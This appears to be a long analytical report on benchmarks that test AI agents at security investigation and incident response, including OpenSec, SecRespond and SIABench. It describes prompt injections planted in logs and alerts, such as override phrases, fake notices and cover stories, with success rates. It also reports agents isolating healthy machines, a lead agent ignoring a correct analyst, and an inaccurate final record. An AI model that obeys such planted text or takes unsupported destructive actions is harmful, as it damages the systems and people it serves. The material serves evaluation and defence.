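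| Checkpoint on SSH-Miner | Detection (of 3) | Planning (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task, with an alert | 3.00 | 1.07 |
| Command in .bashrc, without an alert | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Every model found the scheduled task, but only eight found the command in .bashrc. Another checkpoint covers searching the whole disk for ways the attacker could get back in, and no model averaged more than 0.67 out of 3 on it. Some models may have searched more widely than their scores reflect, because the judges credited only what was in the reports.

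### What the models found and what they would fix

Every model scored higher on detection than on planning, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
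| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 cover only nine machines, because it refused to work on the tenth. Its lead of less than a point on detection means little, but its lead on planning is larger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

The models' average scores also differ a lot by type of problem:

| Type of problem | Detection | Planning |
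|---|---|---|
| Traces of the intrusion, such as malicious files and processes | 75.4% | 46.7% |
| Persistence (ways for the attacker to get back in) | 58.8% | 36.7% |
| Weak settings | 69.1% | 55.3% |
| Software flaws | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | 59.9% | 31.8% |

The low scores for persistence matter most, because the attacker needs only one way back. On the Jenkins-RCE machine, the attacker leaves six, including a hidden administrator account and a scheduled task. If a model had an independent 80% chance of removing each one, it would remove all six only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 26%). An average score therefore makes a repair look closer to success than it is. The scoring of CyberTeam's playbook task is even more lenient, since one good suggestion among ten is enough.

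The agents are still far better at this than the conventional disk scanner in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The scanner scored 43.6% on traces of the intrusion but only 2.1% on persistence, because it looks for known malicious files and settings without connecting them. A SOC that relies on such a scanner would gain a good deal from an agent that finds over half of the backdoors, as long as nobody takes the agent's report as proof that the machine is clean.

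#### What the plans leave out

The plans usually deal with the most visible part of the damage. A worm (a program that spreads by itself) on one of the Linux machines steals several kinds of credentials, such as access tokens and SSH keys. Most models recommended changing the leaked credentials without explaining what to do about each kind. This is a serious gap, because an attacker with a valid key can return even after every malicious file is gone.

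On one of the Windows machines, the attacker guesses a helpdesk password and then takes control through a badly protected system service. Most plans removed the malicious programs but left the weak password and the service unchanged. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both.

The models also rarely checked that the machine would still work properly afterwards. On SSH-Miner, one checkpoint covers restarting the services and confirming that they work. The average planning score was 0.17 out of 2, and the best, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 1. On a machine that runs software in containers (isolated packages), the plans almost never included a check that the company's own container had survived the clean-up. On Jenkins-RCE, the plans closed the unprotected access that had let the attacker in, but few reports mentioned that this could also lock out legitimate users.

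#### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A plan with a correct fix for every problem but no verification would score about 50%. If no wrong fix earned the point for completeness, GPT-5.5, which scored 36%, proposed a correct fix for 36% to 72% of the problems, and Opus 4.7 did so for 66% to 100%. The planning scores therefore don't measure the share of problems for which a model proposed a correct fix.

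The instructions for the Linux machines call for a prioritised plan but not for verification steps or side effects, so the models had to infer that these would count. An experienced responder would include them anyway, but a SOC could also just ask for them.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that asking would help. They gave some models written procedures from a commercial incident response product, including templates for the plan but no answers. GPT-5.4's planning score on SSH-Miner rose from 26% to 83%. Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score rose from 49% to 75%. The models probably already knew something about repairing the damage, since general instructions could hardly have helped this much otherwise. But part of the gain may come from templates that match what the judges look for.

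The procedures can also narrow a search. GLM-5.1's detection score fell 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, probably because the model stopped after working through the listed categories.

Judges give a plan no points at a checkpoint if it risks data loss or disruption without a warning, but they don't count the harmless files or accounts it would remove by mistake. The scoring instructions also don't cover a plan to wipe the machine and reinstall it from a clean copy, which many teams would prefer after an attacker has gained full control. Such a plan would remove all six backdoors on Jenkins-RCE without naming any of them.

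Above all, a plan written for a disk snapshot has no effect on a running system, so the attacker can't react to it, and a command that would crash the server looks much like one that would work.

### Acting while the attack continues

A multi-agent system can contain the wrong machine even when one of its agents has identified the right one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which several agents handled an incident together. The lead agent contained vpn-gw-1. The analyst agent pointed out that the evidence implicated vpn-gw-2, but the lead refused to change the target. The analyst's final record then listed vpn-gw-1 as the contained machine, although its written account correctly named vpn-gw-2, and the run still scored 0.71.

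*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) scores only what the agent does. Each episode simulates an attack like Monday's, with a phishing email, a stolen password, a move to another machine, access to data and an attempt to copy it out. The agent has 15 steps, and in each it can search the logs, read an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a domain (an internet name), reset a user's account or submit its report. Another language model plays the attacker, which advances through these fixed stages unless the agent contains it.

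Every episode also includes evidence in which the attacker has planted instructions. For example, a log entry might contain an instruction to the defender to block a domain that the company needs. An analyst can't avoid such material, because investigating an attack means reading what the attacker wrote.

The benchmark reports several measures besides the share of episodes in which the agent acts at all:

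- Time to first containment is the number of the step at which the agent first isolates a machine, blocks a domain or resets an account.
- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that the agent takes after retrieving trusted evidence about the target.
- Blast radius measures the harm to healthy systems. In the paper, it is the average number of wrong containment actions per episode. In Barnes's post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), it is the number of wrong actions divided by the number of right ones.

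The two definitions of blast radius give very different values for the same behaviour. An agent that took three right actions and one wrong one in every episode would have a blast radius of 1 by the paper's definition and 0.33 by the post's.

#### What counts as a false positive

The post's main finding is that models "lack restraint". GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 episodes, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%.

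An episode counts as a false positive if the agent takes at least one wrong containment action, however many right ones it also takes. GPT-5.2's rate of 82.5% is therefore the share of episodes in which it took a wrong action, not the share of its actions that were wrong. Every episode contains a real attack, so the rate also doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 acted when nothing was happening, although the post's opening describes the models as acting in episodes "they should have left alone".

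The post's blast radius is the ratio of wrong actions to right ones, so it can be used to estimate the share of actions that were wrong. GPT-5.2's blast radius is 0.45, or about 45 wrong actions for every 100 right ones, which means about 31% of its actions were wrong (45/145). The table gives this estimate for all eight models, assuming Barnes calculated the ratio from the total number of actions.

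| Model | Episodes with any action (of 40) | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong actions | Actions with trusted evidence | First action (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 44% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 28% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 31% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 17% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 30% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
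| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 31% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 31% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 41% | 26.7% | 10.6 |

By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 was no more accurate than GPT-5.2. Its false-positive rate was lower mainly because it acted in fewer episodes. It made at least one mistake in 18 of the 25 episodes in which it acted (72%), and the difference from GPT-5.2's 82.5% could easily be due to chance.

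Sonnet 4.5's restraint also had a downside, since the attacker reached the final stage in all 15 episodes where it took no action. Barnes notes that its caution fits Anthropic's published constitution, which puts safety first. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, newer models from the same company, acted in every episode, so this explanation looks doubtful.

The post's claim that an agent with GPT-5.2's false-positive rate "creates more incidents than it resolves" is too strong, since about two thirds of its actions were right. But nearly one in three was wrong, which is far too many for an agent that works without supervision.

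#### Evidence that doesn't support the action

Sonnet 4.6 most often retrieved trusted evidence before acting, yet it took a wrong action in 37 of 40 episodes. Both results are possible because the evidence-gated action rate only requires the evidence to mention the target. A log of an ordinary sign-in to a server meets that requirement but gives no reason to isolate the server. The rate can therefore show that a model acted without checking, but a high rate doesn't show that the model understood what it found.

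According to Barnes, GPT-5.2 tends to err by isolating the machine involved in the attacker's move through the network and by blocking harmless domains with names such as billing.example.com. He suggests that it has learned general rules about what attackers go after and applies them without looking at the case. Some of these actions might be defensible in practice, because a SOC may choose to cut off a machine before the attacker can use it, but OpenSec counts any action outside its list of correct targets as wrong.

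#### How stable the scores are

A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 gives very different numbers for the same models, also from 40 episodes each. GPT-5.2's false-positive rate is 97% instead of 82.5%, and Sonnet 4.5's is 72% instead of 45%. Barnes doesn't explain the change.

It affected one of his conclusions. He had trained a small open model on OpenSec's scoring, and it then acted in 75% of episodes. One version of the paper concludes that the model had learned to act less often, because Sonnet 4.5 had acted in 85% of episodes. Another concludes that it acts more often, because Sonnet 4.5's figure is now 62.5%. Neither version compares the model's behavior before and after training, which would show what it had learned.

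The set-up may also have made the models look worse than they are. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the benchmark's public leaderboard, limits each reply to 600 tokens and doesn't ask models to reason first. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used no reasoning. The instructions also list every containment tool with a usage example, which may encourage models to try them. Barnes noticed that models acted less often in early versions of the test, before he labelled the evidence with its source and reliability. Running the test with full reasoning, and with some episodes that contain no attack, would better show how current models behave. The newest models in the published results date from early 2026.

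### Instructions planted in the evidence

OpenSec has three grades of planted instructions. The crudest tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and these worked in at most 7.5% of episodes. The most elaborate spread the instruction over several steps or languages and worked in at most 15%. The most effective were fake security notices and log entries that look like ordinary SOC material. They worked in 45% of episodes on Opus 4.6, 42.5% on Sonnet 4.6, 25% on GPT-5.2 and 20% on Sonnet 4.5.

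An attacker could use this to make the defender do the damage. For example, a fake notice could persuade an agent to isolate the payment server, which would take it offline without the attacker having to break in.

OpenSec may overcount these failures because it records a violation whenever the agent uses any tool with text that appears only in the planted material, such as a domain name. As written, this rule would also count an agent that searched the logs for the planted domain to check whether the notice was genuine, as a careful analyst would. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the highest violation rates and also retrieved trusted evidence most often, so some of their violations may have been checks of this kind. Counting only containment actions would show whether the rates are exaggerated.

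Planted text can also lead a model to do nothing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a very large technology company and had language models review the alerts. The models removed 90% of the false alarms but also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks whose alerts they reviewed. They missed more attacks when the attacker wrote a cover story into a field that the model would read, for instance by describing data theft as planned maintenance.

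Canale's most successful remedy limited what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts directly to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was at least 90% confident. As a result, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's conclusions. The model, Gemini 4, missed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and an attacker who kept adjusting the cover story failed in all seven attempts. However, the model missed four attacks in three new simulations, and seven failed attempts are too few to rule out a success rate as high as about 35%.

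### When to act and when to check

Agents that act early make mistakes, but waiting gives the attacker time. In an example from Barnes's post, GPT-5.2 begins containment while the attacker is still using the stolen password, whereas Sonnet 4.5 investigates longer and acts only after the attacker has reached the data.

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised, *D* the cost of isolating it if it is healthy, and *L* the further damage that an attacker would do during a ten-minute check. If the check would settle the question, isolating the machine at once is cheaper on average when

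$$(1-p)\,D < p\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

With invented costs for Monday's intrusion, the thresholds look like this:

| Situation | Cost of a wrong isolation (*D*) | Damage during the check (*L*) | Isolate at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's workstation | $200 | $2,000 | 9% |
| File server, attacker looking around | $6,000 | $2,000 | 75% |
| File server, attacker copying contracts | $6,000 | $10,000 | 37.5% |

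An agent that is 60% sure should therefore isolate the workstation immediately but check the file server before isolating it, unless contracts are already leaving the network. How confident an agent should be before isolating a machine depends on the machine, and the agent can't work this out unless it knows what each machine is for.

OpenSec gives one point for a correct containment action and deducts half a point for a wrong one, regardless of which machine is affected. Ignoring the tenth of a point deducted for every step, an agent raises its expected score by acting whenever it is more than one-third confident that the action is correct.

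The total penalty for each type of wrong action is capped at one point, so after isolating two healthy machines, an agent can isolate more with only the usual penalty for taking a step. An agent that fails to contain the attack misses the points for containing it but receives no separate penalty. Barnes acknowledges that an agent can earn a high score by trying every available action, and he warns against using the score alone to decide whether to deploy an agent. He proposes adding a penalty for missed containment later, once models have learned to choose the right targets.

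Automated systems can also pass a doubtful case to a person. *Agentic SABRE* (2026) presents a multi-agent ransomware detector that follows a rule with three outcomes. The detector contains the threat automatically if the estimated risk is very high and the agents' uncertainty is low. It calls in an analyst if the risk is fairly high or the uncertainty is large, and otherwise it allows the activity. The organisation can adjust the thresholds. The calculation above suggests setting them separately for workstations and servers, and counting the minutes an analyst takes to respond as a drawback of asking.

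SOC-bench's design requires the agent to explain this kind of judgement. In Panda, the containment task, Cai and colleagues ask for a short justification that weighs data safety against keeping systems available and the business running. The agent must cite log records and predict what would happen if nobody acted. Such a justification would help evaluators distinguish a model that misjudged the trade-off from one that misread the attack.

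The instructions for SecRespond's two Windows machines warn the agent that another agent will carry out its plan on a working server. The agent must label each step as one that software may run automatically, one that a person must approve first, or one that is off limits. If a step could cut off the defenders' access, the agent may describe the risk and how a person should handle it, but must not write out the command.

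## Why accuracy on single questions does not predict a sound investigation

Suppose the Monday investigation takes ten steps, all of which must go right, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole investigation succeeds is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

An exam made up of the same ten steps as separate questions would give this model 95%. Small differences in such a score have large effects on longer work:

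| Right at each step | All ten steps right | Longest investigation with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that, for language models in general, scores on short tasks can seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish is still growing quickly.

The calculation assumes that steps don't affect one another and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither is true of a real investigation.

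### When one mistake leads to another

Suppose that after its first mistake, the model gets each later step right only 70% of the time, because it is working from a wrong finding. The chance of a flawless investigation is still 60%, since the lower accuracy only affects runs that already contain a mistake. But the chance of getting at least eight of the ten steps right falls from 99% to 83%. This loss matters because a team can often use a report with one or two gaps.

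*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found this kind of dependence by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning before answering reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences of simple steps, especially in puzzles and algorithms. Neither paper is about security, where an agent can discover from a new log record that it has gone wrong.

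Multiplying per-question accuracy can also underestimate how many incidents a model fully solves, because its answers within an incident may not be independent. In SIABench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, and the incidents have about nine questions each. If every question had an independent 82% chance, the model would fully solve about four of the 25 incidents, but it solved eight.

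The mistakes were concentrated in certain incidents. Claude correctly answered all ten questions about one hard network incident, but only a third of the 15 about a hard memory analysis case. Some incidents are more difficult than others, and one wrong answer can lead to several more. A SOC therefore can't work out how many investigations will be right from the accuracy on single questions, and has to count whole investigations instead.

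### When checking helps

An agent that reviews its work can recover from a mistake, but it can also talk itself out of a right answer. At 95% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of damage can outweigh the repairs:

| Review after each step | Right at each step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Fixes half of the mistakes | 97.5% | 78% |
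| Fixes half of the mistakes, spoils 5% of the right answers | 92.75% | 47% |

With half of the mistakes fixed, the review does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 2.6% of the right answers.

When Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review and revise its own triage decisions, it corrected 16 and changed 79 from right to wrong. Their figures imply that it fixed about 14% of the decisions it had first got wrong and spoiled 7% of those it had got right. It made 74 of the 95 changes without retrieving any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read.

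AIDA's separate judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a right one. This suggests that recovering from errors depends on how an agent checks its proposals, though the result comes from the same narrow set of alerts that guided AIDA's design.

### Success on average and success every time

An average also hides whether an agent would reach the same result twice. Evaluators use two measures for this, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets side by side. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

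$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but succeeds in all five only 16.8% of the time.

Those figures apply when every incident has the same 70% chance. Another agent might always solve 70% of the incidents and never solve the rest:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
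|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every incident | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Always solves 70% of incidents, never the others | 70% | 70% | 70% |

One run per incident can't tell these agents apart. With more runs, an evaluator can estimate both measures by counting. If an agent solves an incident in seven of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose two of those runs. At least one of the two succeeded in 42 of the pairs (93%), and both did in 21 (47%). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for at least one success, where *N* is the number of runs and *C* the number of successes:

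$$1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Real agents can fall between the two extremes. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents resist attacks, the average success rate was 72% for a single attempt and 60% for succeeding in all five attempts. If every task had had the same 72% chance of success on each attempt, the second figure would have been about 20%.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is of little use to a SOC unless somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, and that is harder for defenders than for attackers. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is closer to what a team needs from an agent that works unsupervised.

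#### Repeated investigations

Few security studies report how often an agent solves the same case on every run. Jajodia and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three times each on SIABench, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Overall scores changed little, though GPT-4o's varied more on the harder incidents. The models did not always use the same commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final outcome. The results show how much the scores varied, but not how many questions a model got right in all three runs.

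*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public competition run by the log-software company Splunk. The questions cover an attack on a website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Each model attempted every question three times, with hints after wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 90 of its 93 attempts, so it must have succeeded all three times on at least 28 of the 31 questions. GPT-5.5 was wrong nine times, so it must have succeeded all three times on between 22 and 28 questions.

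A middling average leaves much more room for inconsistency than a high one. ALERT-BENCH tested five ways of organising GPT-4.1's work. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were caught by at least one method, but only 32 (14%) were caught by all five. Because the methods differed, these figures show how easily the verdict on an attack could change, but they don't measure how much it would vary by chance across identical reruns. The methods agreed much more on harmless alerts, and all five dismissed 879 of the 1,022.

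High agreement between repeated runs can hide disagreement about the few items that matter, because most items are harmless. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identically configured runs of a language-model system that looks for bugs in code. The system gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93% of 8,115 candidates. Yet the ten runs together found four of five vulnerabilities, while a typical single run found only one.

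Similarly, a total can stay stable across runs while the individual results change. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks models' incident-response plans against an organisation's rules, repeated its analysis of 200 incidents three times. The share of incidents with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%, a difference of one incident. But two runs that each found violations in 174 incidents could have as few as 148 of those incidents in common.

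### Knowledge tests and contests in CAIBench

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), reports a frequently quoted gap between knowledge and performance. The researchers, mostly from Alias Robotics, combined existing tests with contests of their own. Models scored roughly 70% on most of the knowledge tests, which include two of CTIBench's tasks, and up to 89% on the easiest. The researchers report success rates of 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests and conclude that knowing about security does not give a model the ability to attack or defend.

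The contests differ from the exams in much more than the number of steps. In a 20-minute match, two teams each get a copy of the same vulnerable service. One agent on each team attacks the opposing team's copy while the other repairs their own team's copy. Teams earn points for capturing hidden strings and for keeping their service running. An exam question about a type of flaw involves no code to repair, no opponent and no time limit.

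The contest figures are also shares of matches won, so they depend on the opponent. GPT-5 beat alias1, one of Alias Robotics' own models, on four of ten machines, tied on four and lost on two, so its 40% doesn't mean it failed at 60% of the work. If both models improved equally, the number of wins might not change. Subtracting 40% from 70% therefore doesn't measure how much worse a model does when a task has many steps.

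CAIBench's comparison between models is better evidence. On CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, four of the models scored between 87% and 89%. On Cybench, a set of practical hacking puzzles, the same four scored 10%, 14%, 28% and 31%. Their CyberMetric scores were too close together to predict this threefold difference. However, Cybench tests breaking into systems, so the results are weak evidence about investigations.

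### The same incident in two formats

A cleaner experiment would give one model the same incident in different formats. Jajodia and colleagues came close when they compared asking SIABench's questions one at a time with asking all the questions about an incident together. The evidence and the questions were the same. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly:

| Type of incident | GPT-4o, one at a time | GPT-4o, all together | GPT-5, one at a time | GPT-5, all together |
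|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory analysis | 57% | 42% | 76% | 62% |
| Malware | 59% | 40% | 76% | 61% |
| Network traffic | 51% | 30% | 88% | 75% |
| Other, such as phishing and server logs | 73% | 49% | 80% | 69% |

When only the format changed, GPT-5 scored 11 to 15 points lower and GPT-4o 15 to 24 points lower. The researchers suggest that an agent with many questions can fixate on one and overlook others. That is a problem of managing attention and may have little to do with errors building up from step to step. Both formats specify what to look for, so the drop could be larger in an investigation that starts with only an alert.

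Kassianik and colleagues supplied the correct answers to earlier questions for 23 of their 31 questions, but they compared scores with and without those answers only when the models had no tools or logs. In that setting, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.8% of the points with the earlier answers and 50.0% without them, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18.9% with them and 13.1% without them.

These figures don't measure how well an agent recovers from its own errors, because no agent was carrying out an investigation. A model that scores 50% without seeing any logs can probably recall some answers from the public competition or guess them from the questions. The earlier answers may only have helped it recall later ones. With tools, Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, but it was still given the correct earlier answers, so the score reflects its ability to answer follow-up questions more than its ability to investigate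 from scratch.

Very few direct comparisons of this kind exist, and neither of these separates the effect of accumulated mistakes from other causes. A better experiment would run the same agent on the same logs three times: with separate questions and correct earlier answers, with the same questions and the agent's own earlier answers, and with only the first alert. Comparing the first two runs would measure the effect of inherited mistakes, and comparing the last two would measure how much the questions help. Much of the material already exists, because *DiagChain* turns ExCyTIn-Bench's eight attacks into full reconstructions.

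Grading an open-ended investigation would require checking more than the verdict. *SIR-Bench* (2026) notes that an agent can reach the right triage decision through flawed reasoning, or investigate soundly and still miss an important finding. Its 794 cases therefore test whether the agent uncovers specific findings, and its grader assumes that nothing happened unless the agent provides evidence beyond the original alert.

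### The case for separate questions

Scores on separate questions still show a model's weaknesses better than a single final score does. On SIABench, GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions about stolen credentials but 64% of those about the attacker's control channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite pattern, with 64% and 76%. Each group has fewer than 30 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a team could use such results to decide which findings to check by hand, which it couldn't do with only the number of incidents fully solved.

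The separate scores in *DiagChain* can show more exactly where a model is weak. On medium-length attacks in raw logs, Qwen-3-32b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each found evidence for 84% of the steps, but Qwen left out more than twice as much of what it had found as DeepSeek did. These omissions are Qwen's main problem, and better search would do little to fix them.

Accuracy on questions can rank models correctly even when it poorly predicts how many investigations will succeed. Across the 11 models on SIABench, no model fully solved more incidents than a model with a higher average on the questions. But these questions were linked, and the models answered them with tools and real evidence, which makes them a much better guide than an exam about definitions.

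The gap between formats may narrow as models improve. GPT-5 lost less accuracy than GPT-4o when given all the questions together, and three models scored above 90% on the Boss of the SOC questions. Newer models are stronger still, and small gains at each step compound over an investigation. But teams will probably give better models longer cases, and even at 99% accuracy per step, a 50-step investigation succeeds only about 61% of the time.

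## How the framework, budget, grader and refusals change the score

Kassianik and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Boss of the SOC (BOTS) questions twice in July 2026, ten days apart. It earned 91.4% of the points the first time and 78.8% the second. The scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 14.2 and 12.5 points over the same ten days. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account between the runs, but the researchers do not attribute the drop to that, because OpenAI may also have changed the systems that run the models.

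A score therefore depends not only on the model but also on the provider's service and rules, the agent framework, the budget and the grader.

### What a larger budget buys

Kassianik and colleagues compared how well models attack and defend at the same cost. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and the defence tasks were the 31 BOTS questions. Every model ran in the same simple loop and had three attempts at each task, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt in most runs.

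On the puzzles, the recorded spending is all on reasoning, meaning the tokens the model reads and writes. Investigations also include spending on outside lookups. A web search costs half a cent, and the ownership history of an internet domain costs $1.29. Searches of the Splunk logs count as free. The paper's results table gives one total for reasoning and lookups, so it doesn't show how each model split its spending.

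Dividing the totals by the 93 attempts gives these averages for BOTS:

| Model | Points earned | Cost per attempt | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $0.31 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (first run) | 92.1% | $0.36 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $0.34 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $0.61 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 77.8% | $0.77 | 36 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $0.47 | 48 |

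The models that searched most did worst, probably because they kept searching after missing the important record. (The paper's own figure for Opus 4.8, $2.98 per 1,000 points, seems to be three times too high, because it divides the cost of three attempts at every question by the points from one.)

To see what extra money buys, the researchers went back through the finished runs and counted every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure:

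| Model | Cybench, $0.80 limit | Cybench, full run | BOTS, $0.80 limit | BOTS, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that more spending improves attack but does not improve defence in the same way. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6). The DeepSeek v4 Pro results can't be used to test it, because the model's Cybench run had a $0.75 limit to begin with. A simpler explanation for both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is that each gained little on the test where it already scored above 90%.

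The remaining model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, gained nothing on BOTS despite plenty of room to improve. The researchers also doubled its spending limit to $4.20, and its score rose by only 0.9 points. But the run with the higher limit cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50, so most attempts must have ended long before reaching the limit. The experiment therefore shows little about what DeepSeek v4 Flash could do if it kept working.

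The same thing happened in APTInvestBench, the test that gives credit only for attacker actions proven from records. When Wang and colleagues raised MiniMax-M3's output allowance from 50,000 tokens to a million, its median output rose only from 26,000 to 27,100 tokens. A limit matters when agents reach it, as they did in ExCyTIn-Bench with only five turns.

Price is also a poor guide to quality. 商傳媒 reports that the cost per call on Sec-ACE's capture-the-flag puzzles ranged from $0.06 to $3.84, with no direct link to performance. These prices exclude the largest expense, staff. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to catch a wrong answer, that answer costs $10, about 32 times the price of an average Opus 4.8 attempt.

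### One model in four frameworks

The main results in APTInvestBench come from agents running in Codex. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of that choice by running one model, MiniMax-M3, on 56 cases in four frameworks: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and Ref-ReAct, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

| Framework | Proof retrieved | Retrieved proof cited | Citation coverage | Records cited per proven action | Median time |
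|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42.8% | 69.0% | 29.6% | 7.1 | 8.4 min |
| Claude Code | 38.1% | 71.0% | 27.1% | 8.2 | 4.2 min |
| OpenCode | 39.8% | 74.3% | 29.6% | 8.2 | 4.1 min |
| Ref-ReAct | 36.5% | 88.6% | 32.3% | 15.0 | 6.5 min |

The simple loop retrieved the least proof but had the highest citation coverage, because its reports left out much less of what it had found. It also cited about twice as many records for each action it proved, all of which an analyst would have to check. The benchmark doesn't penalise extra citations, so part of the loop's lead may come from citing more records. Codex and OpenCode had the same coverage, but OpenCode took half the time.

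The best and worst frameworks differ by 5.2 points, or 19 of 362 provable actions, while the best and worst models in Codex differ by 44 points. The choice of model therefore seems to matter far more for this task. Some of the 5.2 points may come from differences in reasoning effort, because the researchers set it to high in Codex and Claude Code and left it unset in the other two frameworks.

Testing a single model also can't show whether some models suit some frameworks better. OpenAI's models took the top places in APTInvestBench while running in Codex, OpenAI's own framework, which the MiniMax and DeepSeek models also had to use. Running GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode would show how much of its lead depends on Codex.

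Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found a much larger effect in CAIBench's attack-and-defence contests, where the fit between model and framework changed results by a factor of up to 2.6. Contests may exaggerate this effect because a slightly faster agent can win outright.

Instructions can affect a score more than the framework does. In SecRespond, a test of repairing hacked machines, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Pro written procedures and kept the framework the same. Its planning score rose by 52 points on one machine and 45 on another. The larger gain exceeds the gap between the best and worst planners on SecRespond's main leaderboard.

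### Who checks the answer

Tests of investigation use four main kinds of grading, sometimes in combination:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | CyberSOCEval, Sec-ACE's investigations | A lucky guess earns full marks, and good work with one wrong detail can earn nothing |
| Text similarity | CyberTeam's timelines | The score hardly changes when two events swap places |
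| Expert checklist | SecRespond | Sound work that the experts did not foresee earns nothing |
| Model judge | SecRespond, Elastic's tests | The judge may prefer a certain style, or its own developer's models |

Even when questions have exact answers, the scoring method can change which model ranks higher. BOTS questions are worth different numbers of points, and using a hint deducts some. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% by points, against 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol's first run, but Sol answered more questions correctly, 91 of 93 against 90. Sol's second run had only five more wrong answers than its first but scored 12.6 percentage points lower.

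#### Judges that are also contestants

SecRespond combines the last two methods. The three judges that apply its checklist are Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. All three are also among the 23 models being graded, and Opus 4.7 came first.

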